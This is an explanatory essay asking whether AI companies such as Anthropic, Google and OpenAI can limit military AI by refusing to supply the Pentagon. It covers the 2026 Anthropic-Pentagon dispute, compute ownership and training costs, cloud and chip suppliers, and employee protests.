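# Can AI companies limit military AI by refusing to supply it?

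## The argument, and how militaries come to use commercial AI

A handful of private companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI models, and armed forces have begun to use those models for intelligence analysis, planning and paperwork. Could the companies slow or limit military AI by refusing to supply it? For years the question was mostly theoretical, because no military relied heavily on these models. By early 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had come to rely on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon began replacing Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake to have been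 "solely reliant on one model", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### What a company would be withholding

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and a frontier company is one that trains such models. The frontier companies discussed most below are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Because their models are general-purpose, militaries can use them without anyone first developing a military model. When Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, Palantir's chief technology officer promoted the product with the example of an American insurer. The insurer had used 78 AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task of many steps) to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to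 three hours, and he said the government would now get the same advantage.

Training an AI model is expensive. A company runs vast amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers until the output is good. This takes large data centres full of specialised chips, known as compute. Inference is each later use of the finished model, when someone types a question and the chips calculate an answer. A single answer costs very little, but serving a million users still takes a lot of chips.

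Training a model produces a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model without its maker's help. Frontier companies mostly keep their weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off an ordinary customer by closing an account. A company that publishes its weights, creating an open-weight model, cannot get the copies back. A military with a copy on its own closed network falls between those two cases. How the copy gets there affects what the company can still withhold.

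### From contract to classified network

Claude's route into the US military is unusually well documented because the lawsuit over its removal made the details public. The route had five stages: a contract, an integrator, security approval, installation and use.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The contract documents were not public until the news site The Intercept sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. Those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified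 networks. The Pentagon was buying labour as well as software. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in military conflict, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department. If a company withdraws, the Pentagon loses the help of those engineers, whether or not it keeps the model weights.

An intelligence analyst can't do much with an AI model alone. The model needs a connection to military data, a user interface, and controls over who may see what. These come from an integrator, a contractor that builds other companies' models into military systems. Palantir did this for Claude, building it into its own AI platform on Amazon Web Services servers. Palantir's software also runs the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine intelligence and select targets. Maven grew out of a pilot project that the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, describes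 as a joint effort with leading technology companies. Claude was available on Palantir's classified platform about eight months before Anthropic signed its own $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, so for a while Anthropic supplied the Pentagon only indirectly, through Palantir.

A company and its product need separate security approval. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic got both, an account neither side disputed. A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude under FedRAMP, its vetting programme for cloud services, and for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information. Each new Claude model then had to pass further tests. The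 cloud providers and the Pentagon checked its security, tested it on prompts that imitated real work, and compared its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic did not run or supervise the evaluation.

Systems that handle classified data need a higher level of approval. The US government classifies its secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, according to DW. Impact Level 6 covers networks that handle secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official label for systems above that. Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with a Level 6 accreditation in 2024, which probably explains why a young AI company would use them to reach classified networks.

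By May 2026, more companies were set to supply AI for the military's classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight whose products would go onto Level 6 and Level 7 networks: SpaceX (the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The release called all eight frontier AI companies, which is a loose use of the term, since Nvidia mainly designs chips and Oracle mainly rents out computing. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the eight were already on contract while others were still finalising the details, so being named in the release did not mean that a company's products were already in use.

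Users of a commercial chatbot depend on the company's servers, but the military does not once a model is installed on its own systems. According to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once it was running on Pentagon systems, nor could it read the military's prompts. The installed model does not learn or drift, so improving it means training a new model and replacing the old one entirely. The company's rules about permitted uses are contract terms that it has no technical way to enforce.

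A company that refuses to supply a military can withhold its next model, its engineers' help, and legal permission to keep using the current model, but it cannot shut the current model off. Withholding the next model probably matters most, because a year-old model is well behind the newest ones, but the effect is slow.

Anthropic and Palantir promised faster processing of large amounts of data, help in spotting patterns, quicker document review, and support for officials making decisions under time pressure. Far more people use the technology through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which had 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to the May release. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August. But people with access to a frontier model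 may not get full value from it. The release highlighted hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal, yet in September an official with access told Vincent, "I can't build agents." The same official paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The complaint was about missing connections around the model, so it is little evidence of which company's model is better.

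### Why the supplier is no longer an arms maker

Bowne (2023), a military lawyer, contrasts AI with earlier military technologies in the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. National security needs drove the earlier technologies, and federal money developed them, but commercial industry funds most AI and develops it for civilian customers. The Pentagon lags far behind in using it. A government can set the terms from the start when it funds an invention, but when it is just another customer it has to persuade companies to work with it.

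An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) disputes that this is new, listing radar, jet engines and GPS as technologies that private industry supplied without any "corporate veto power over military use". Private companies did build the hardware, but the article is misleading about who was in charge. The Pentagon ran and paid for the GPS programme, and its contractors had no separate product to withhold.

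The first difference is in customers and revenue. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, sells almost everything it makes to the US government or to foreign governments that Washington approves, and it could not refuse the Pentagon for long and survive. For a frontier AI company, the Pentagon is a minor customer. Anthropic's agreement was capped at $200 million over two years. After the Pentagon blacklisted it, the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company with that much other business can afford to lose the Pentagon's, but a government can also threaten the rest of its business.

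AI companies also face pressure from their staff. Many AI researchers signed up to build general-purpose products, whereas engineers who join a missile manufacturer know they will be making weapons. Rival companies would gladly hire these researchers, so their objections carry weight with management. Employee protests in 2018 led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the forerunner of today's Maven system. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

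Most AI companies are not inclined to refuse military work. Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms and found that they generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. Its contracting rules deterred them most.

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that a refusal would work runs like this:

1. A few companies hold the scarce inputs to frontier AI: the compute, the people who know how to train the models, and the weights.
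2. Important military uses need those inputs.
3. No good substitute is quickly available.
4. The companies can refuse, and can keep refusing.
5. The government cannot compel them, or will not.

Therefore a refusal slows or constrains military AI.

Together, the premises imply that AI companies have leverage, meaning they can change what a government does by withholding something it would find hard to replace. A substitute is another model or supplier that can do the same military job well enough, even if not as well. Switching time is the time between losing one model and having a substitute approved and working.

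The argument needs all five premises, but each can hold to a degree, or only for some uses. If intelligence analysis needs a frontier model and missile guidance does not, the argument applies to analysis but not to missile guidance. Accepting it for one use does not mean accepting it for "military AI" as a whole, and people on both sides often overlook this.

The conclusion also contains two claims, one about slowing the military and one about constraining it. Slowing means delaying a capability. Constraining means stopping the military from using a capability in some particular way for as long as the constraint lasts. The delay is the time it takes to switch to a substitute, minus the time the military can keep running its old copy. If a substitute takes eight months to approve and install, and the old model stays in service for six of them, the refusal leaves the military with no model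 for two months, followed by a substitute that may do some things worse. If the old copy can run for all eight months, there is no gap. Constraining is harder than slowing, because if the constraint ends when another supplier steps in, the refusal has only caused a delay.

Refusals can also be full, where the company withholds its model from the military, or conditional, where it supplies the model but forbids certain uses. Anthropic's was conditional, though the Pentagon's response turned it into something close to a full withdrawal. The two kinds rely on different premises. A full refusal gives up any say over how the military uses AI in exchange for whatever delay it causes. A conditional refusal lets the company keep some say, but its influence then depends on whether the military will honour terms that the company cannot enforce or even monitor.

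The number of companies that refuse also matters a great deal. If only one does, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, because the company's competitors are the obvious substitutes. If every frontier company refused together, the military would have to fall back on older models, open-weight models or models it built itself, and premise 3 would look much stronger. Premises 4 and 5 would then be harder to defend. Each company would have to hold out while the others were free to defect and take the contract, and a government facing the loss of every supplier would have far more reason to compel them by law. Arguments for corporate leverage are often plausible for the case where all companies refuse, but are then applied to the case where only one does.

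### Who believes it

Some of the strongest claims that AI companies can limit military AI come from people who want to take that power away from them. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He had also warned the company that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling production for national defence, which would have meant treating Claude as essential. Michael went further in a memorandum of March 2026, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had largely backed away from that claim by August. *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, observes that American companies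 may resist defence work or attach conditions to it, while Chinese companies legally cannot.

Anthropic itself claimed much less. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

Hegseth and Michael are again the most prominent of those who deny that the power exists, or at least that it lasts. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", and that Grok was much faster than either. Both men have an incentive to say this. Their two positions are compatible if a company has strong leverage when it refuses but loses it once the military has finished switching to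 other suppliers. The Pentagon now says it is building its systems to prevent dependence on any one vendor, which is an attempt to make premise 3 false before any company refuses.

A third group is mainly concerned with whether companies should have this power, rather than whether they do. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), argues that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. An essay on Schneier on Security, the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, reaches a similar conclusion despite its distrust of the Pentagon. It argues that if the public finds AI surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it should pass laws against them rather than count on companies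 to prevent them. Whether a refusal would work is a separate question, since a veto can be effective even if it is illegitimate.

A Fox News opinion article also calls for legislation. It further proposes government-controlled research for classified uses, government ownership of core defence algorithms, and less reliance on private frontier companies. These further proposals assume that the government does depend on those companies and could pay to end that dependence.

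## Computing power: who owns it, and whether a military could buy its own

A government that wanted to stop depending on frontier companies would first need compute, most of which private companies own. Compute is easier to count than the other inputs in the first premise, skilled people and weights. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, while running a finished one for a military takes fairly little, so the ownership figures are mainly relevant to whether a military could train its own model.

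### Who owns the chips

Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 units. The world had about 20 million units at the end of 2025. Most company figures below come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports Epoch AI's estimates.

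| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 million | 5% |
| xAI | about 0.6 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 4 million | 21% |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because they rent almost all the compute they use. Governments have no row either. Outside China, their chips fall under "everyone else", along with those of smaller cloud firms and ordinary businesses.

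No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from financial data. Its *Methodology* divides the revenue that chip makers report by estimated prices to get a number of chips. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and financial analysts estimate how much each of them buys. Epoch AI then checks those estimates against the buyers' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure implied that Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending had fallen during an AI building boom. Finally, it runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and reports the median and the spread.

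The range of an estimate can be wide, such as 3.1 million to 4.5 million units for the chips Google designs itself. The count also leaves out chips smuggled into China, and the H100-equivalent ignores differences in memory and networking that affect how useful a chip is. The main finding holds despite these limitations, because the five companies would still own most of the world's AI compute if the estimate of their share were ten percentage points too high. Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

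The best evidence on government ownership is a little older. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists 500 large AI systems, compiled from web searches, company announcements and existing rankings and checked by hand. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the listed computing power in 2019 and about 15% in early 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the true public share is probably even lower. The United States hosted about 75% of the listed computing power and China about 15%. China's share is smaller in Epoch AI's count, which covers different systems at a later date and groups them by owner instead of location.

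The largest public machine that Pilz and colleagues found was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The machine cost about $600 million and had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus, which cost about $7 billion. xAI's newer site, Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's latest estimate. El Capitan has about 3% of that.

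Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft own the next four largest data centres. Anthropic uses Amazon's and OpenAI uses Oracle's. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of these sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and sometimes from the cooling equipment on their roofs. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is too rough to settle close rankings, such as the one in November, when Amazon's site was first at the start of the month and Colossus 2 was first by the end. A military site of this size would still be hard to miss, but a secret site of under 100 megawatts could easily escape notice.

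### A measure of concentration

Competition regulators measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which scores 2,600. American regulators call a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it scores above that.

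The squared shares of AI compute owned by the five large companies and xAI add up to 25² + 17² + 13² + 11² + 5² + 3² = 1,238. The Chinese companies and "everyone else" add very little if they consist of many small owners. If the Chinese companies acted as one, and the rest consisted of owners as large as Oracle, the total would reach about 1,360. In both cases, the market is only moderately concentrated.

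How concentrated computing power is depends on which market is measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million. If those five were the whole market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, would be about 2,200. The HHI is higher among chip makers. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), so Nvidia alone contributes at least 3,600.

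A high score means there are few sellers, but leverage also depends on what happens when one of them refuses. Suppose Anthropic withdrew from the market of five developers. The HHI among the remaining four would rise to about 2,800, but the Pentagon would lose little if one of those four was willing to supply it and had spare capacity. The index also doesn't measure how much the buyer needs. A customer who wants a thousandth of the supply can usually find it even in a concentrated market.

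A supplier can also have leverage when the index is low. Anthropic had leverage in early 2026 that no measure of chip ownership would have shown. Ownership of compute was only moderately concentrated and at least four companies were training frontier models, but Anthropic had leverage because the Pentagon had approved and installed its model first.

### What it costs to train a frontier model

The cost of a training run can be estimated from how many calculations it needs, how fast a chip does them, and what an hour on that chip costs.

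chip-hours = calculations ÷ (chip's top speed per second × share of top speed achieved × 3,600)

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates was for Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and Pilz and colleagues assume that training achieves 40% of that speed. The run would therefore take about 350 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 100,000 chips. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, it would cost between $500 million and a little over $1 billion. This agrees fairly well with Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies have probably done larger runs since without disclosing their size.

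But a military that budgeted only for the final training run would fall far short of the cost of developing a model. Before that run, a company pays for experiments, failed ideas, artificially generated training data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, about 10% of it on the final runs of released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

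These sums would take up a much larger share of some military budgets than others. Military spending in 2024 was roughly $1 trillion in the United States, $82 billion in the UK and $65 billion in France. The table compares this spending with that of frontier companies and with the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at $38 billion. Colossus 2 has slightly more than one gigawatt.

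| Expense | Share of US military spending | Share of UK | Share of France |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs in 2024: $0.5 billion | 0.05% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024: $5 billion | 0.5% | 6% | 8% |
| One-gigawatt data centre, up front: $38 billion | 4% | 46% | 58% |
| A year of Anthropic's compute at its late-2026 rate: $40 billion | 4% | 49% | 62% |

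The last row includes the cost of serving Anthropic's customers, so it overstates what a military would need for training. The data centre is also a one-off purchase. Spreading its price over five years and adding $0.9 billion a year in running costs gives a total of $8.5 billion a year, which is under 1% of American military spending, 10% of Britain's and 13% of France's. The United States could pay for a frontier training programme out of its defence budget. Britain or France would have to give up something very large to do so, such as a big part of its equipment programme.

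A middle power might settle for staying behind the leading AI companies. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and training compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, amounts that either the British or the French defence ministry could afford. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower may be able to skip many experiments because the leaders' results show which ideas work, but they consider the evidence inconclusive because they could compare only three companies. Followers also learn from the leaders' products. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to imitate it. A state that built a model this way would still depend on frontier companies, at least to keep selling to the public.

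### What holds a rich buyer up

Money is the main limit for Britain and France, but for the Pentagon it is probably construction time. xAI's Colossus 2 had nothing running in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's site records. It had 280,000 H100-equivalents that October and 560,000 the following April, and it reached today's 1.475 million after about 21 months. xAI builds unusually fast, and the Pentagon would probably take longer, especially if the building had to meet the rules for classified work. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana already appears in Epoch AI's records for December 2024, and Meta should finish it in 2028.

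The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a military that took 21 months to copy Colossus 2 would open its data centre when the largest commercial site was eight times as big. The projects now under way suggest slower growth, with Hyperion reaching about two and a half times the size of Colossus 2 in 2028, but the military's site would still be well behind when it opened.

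Electricity is the main reason large sites take so long. Pilz and colleagues expected electricity supply to limit growth more than money or chip production. Colossus 2 can draw 1,246 megawatts, about one and a half times San Diego's average demand, and few places have that much to spare.

A million H100-equivalents is 5% of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the largest technology companies have already ordered much of what the factories will produce. An industry analyst cited by Epoch AI claims that even Google has had to buy Nvidia's chips in bulk because it could not get enough of its own. Washington might get chips sooner by compelling suppliers to serve it first, but London and Paris have no such power over American companies. They also need American permission to import the best chips, and as Pilz and colleagues point out, the United States could use its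 control of the supply chain to block a foreign project. A middle power that built its own frontier data centre to avoid relying on American AI companies would therefore still rely on the American government for access to chips.

A military would also need people who know how to run training on this scale, and few of them work for governments.

Existing government machines fall far short. El Capitan, for example, would need about eleven months to repeat Grok 4's final training run, even if the laboratory stopped all its other work. Adding experiments in the proportions Denain and Wu found would bring the total to between four and ten years.

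Renting computing power would take a military months, whereas building a new site takes years. The five leading developers were using about 6 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even a refusal by all five would not cover most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own about 7 million. Subtracting everything that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from any provider still leaves about 4 million, more than twice what OpenAI had. Most of that already has paying users, whom the military would have to outbid or displace. A joint refusal by the frontier companies would therefore not keep a determined US government from training a model unless the cloud companies also refused.

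### Running a model is much cheaper

A military that already has a model's weights needs chips only to run the model (inference), not to train it. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how many. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 on inference for around a billion users, which works out to one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users. At that rate, the 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, would need about 1,100 H100-equivalents.

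Military users would probably need more than that. Many of ChatGPT's users ask a few short questions a week, while an intelligence system may read thousands of documents an hour, and an agent can work for hours on a single task. If each military user needed ten times as much compute as a ChatGPT user, the total would be about 11,000 chips. Renting them at commercial prices would cost between $150 million and $300 million a year, and if they were the newest chips, they would draw about 10 megawatts. If each user needed a hundred times as much compute as a ChatGPT user, the rent would be $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year, still no more than 0.3% of American military spending. Secure buildings and duplicate sites would raise the cost, but it would still be affordable.

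Britain or France could afford the smaller system too. El Capitan has the equivalent of roughly 44,000 H100s, four times what the smaller system would need. So the concentration of compute gives companies hardly any leverage over a military that is happy to keep using the model it has. Companies gain leverage when the military wants a better model, because somebody has to train it.

### Cloud companies and chip makers could refuse too

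According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. More recently, Anthropic has also rented from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon, Google and SpaceX are all on the Pentagon's May 2026 list of suppliers for its classified networks. So when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it was relying on computing power from companies that do business with the Pentagon.

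If those companies sided with the government, they could seriously harm Anthropic for refusing, since it could not quickly replace the computing capacity. But they have a strong commercial reason not to, because Anthropic is worth much more to them as a computing customer than the Pentagon is. In 2022 the Pentagon signed a cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that covers every level of classification and is worth up to $9 billion over several years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

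A cloud company could also refuse the military directly. This would be stronger in one respect than a model developer's refusal, because the company operating the servers can, at least physically, shut down a model already in use. Microsoft did something similar in September 2025, when it disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The Pentagon has protected itself by splitting its classified cloud work among four companies, which together own about 60% of the world's AI compute. It would be left without a cloud provider only if all four refused together, and none has shown any sign of wanting to refuse.

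Nvidia is the most concentrated point in the supply chain, but a refusal there would work slowly. Chips that a customer already has keep working for years, and Google, Amazon and AMD make alternatives. Small orders are also hard to stop, because much of Nvidia's hardware reaches its users through server makers and distributors. The US government uses the law to keep advanced chips from China, yet researchers cited by Epoch AI estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that smugglers got more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips into the country in 2024. Nvidia could delay a military that wanted a million chips for training, but it would struggle to keep 11,000 from one that only wanted to run a model.

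## Researchers and data: what companies hold and what militaries hold

A military that had bought a million chips would still need training data and people who could train a frontier model. Frontier companies employ most of those people. Companies also hold most of the data that goes into a general-purpose model, but states hold almost all records of combat.

### How many people can build a frontier model

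The best recent count is from the British company Zeki Data, which in August 2026 tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki relied on public information, so it may have missed some people. But its figure also includes specialists in fields such as robotics and computer vision, many of whom have probably never worked on training a frontier model.

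A single model needs far fewer people. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 authors, including some data annotators and business staff, on the technical report for V3, the model that brought it close to the American companies at the end of 2024. That is about 1% of the people Zeki tracks. A government would have to find a team whose members had built such a model before, but it would not have to hire away a whole industry.

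Experience matters because much of the knowledge is unwritten. A published paper describes the training run that worked but rarely explains which data mixtures failed, how to tell early that a run is going wrong, or how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together when some break every day. Companies have also become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months. The quickest way to get this knowledge is to hire someone who has it. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI, and two years later Reflection was on the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified networks.

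Governments and universities can't match what the companies pay. In 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, while the law capped most US federal salaries at $164,200. The cap is now a little under $200,000, and few university professors earn much more than that. Nolan compares today's pay at the top AI companies to that of professional athletes, with shares that can make early employees billionaires. A government could get around its own pay scale by using a contractor, as the United States does at Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratory, but it would still have no shares to offer.

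Researchers move often, mostly from one AI company to another. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In mid-2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Anthropic's ratio was 22 to one. So the first premise, that a few companies hold the scarce inputs, is only partly true of people. A company that refuses military work keeps its chips and weights, but any employee who disagrees can take what they know to a rival that supplies the Pentagon.

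### Belfield's argument

The same scarcity might give researchers power over their own employers. Belfield (2020) argued this in *Activism by the AI Community*, using the standard idea from labour economics that one side has bargaining power when it can impose losses on the other for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing its own.

By that measure AI researchers looked strong. Their employers could not easily replace them or keep products running with only a few staff. Demand for their skills exceeded supply, so anyone who quit could soon find another well-paid job. Companies like Google also depended more on public goodwill than Palantir, which had a few large clients. Many researchers also seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. But researchers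 were poorly organised, since few belonged to a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Belfield also described AI staff as a "veto player", a group whose agreement is needed for any change. The Pentagon and company managers seemed to think military AI was a matter between the two of them until Google's employees forced the company out of Project Maven in 2018. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, as saying in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" and should vote with their feet.

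Belfield expected this power to weaken if universities trained enough new people to meet demand, or if the work became more routine. A larger community might also be less united, and those who favoured military work might organise better than those who opposed it.

### The employee letters of 2026

In February 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's demands, staff at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It urged both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The letter had more than 200 signatures by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by March 10, according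 to Fortune (2026). HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reported that workers at Amazon and Microsoft were among those who signed similar letters.

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, left the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff dissent probably contributed to his response, but so did the boycott.

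After news of a likely Pentagon contract leaked in April, nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against it, and the total later reached about 1,000. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The February letter had asked for limits on use, but this one asked Google to reject all classified work. Google signed the contract anyway. It lets the military use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", so the law, not the company, sets the limits.

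Turner, a DeepMind researcher, thought that one person might achieve what 1,000 signatures could not. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes Turner's attempt to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to leave. Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he co-signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. More than 250 DeepMind employees petitioned him to fight the deal, according to Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative contract language and a system of oversight, but heard nothing more after fairly junior staff reviewed it. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the contract, but guesses that he never threatened to leave, reasoning that Google would otherwise have won at least some binding limits.

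That guess is hard to check. Dean did leave in August, along with three other senior researchers, to start a company. In a note added to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner acknowledged that no public information linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Google had already signed by August, so Dean's departure can't show what a threat to leave would have done in April.

Others resigned individually. Turner left in June. So did a Google director who objected to the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military work for the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several more who had resigned or were about to (Slashdot, 2026, *Google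 Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). None of these departures is known to have changed the contract.

### Why scarcity was not enough

Belfield left open whether researchers would stay scarce. What companies now pay them suggests they have. But a company gives way to its staff only if it expects losing them to do more harm than refusing the customer. When Google refused in 2018, it lost a contract. By April 2026, it stood to lose more by refusing, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut Anthropic's products out of specified government systems and contracts. A refusal by Google would also have denied the military less than in 2018, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

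Staff pressure was also weaker in 2026. About 3,000 people, roughly 3.5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, signed the 2018 letter. The 1,000 who signed in 2026 were about 0.5% of a much larger workforce. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), former employee Laura Nolan attributes this partly to layoffs, which had made people more cautious, and partly to Google shutting down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise after 2018. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract.

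A petition puts little pressure on an employer unless its signers are prepared to stop working. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike, but says one is not close. The events of 2026 therefore show that letters and scattered resignations could not stop these contracts, but not what would happen if the whole Gemini team walked out.

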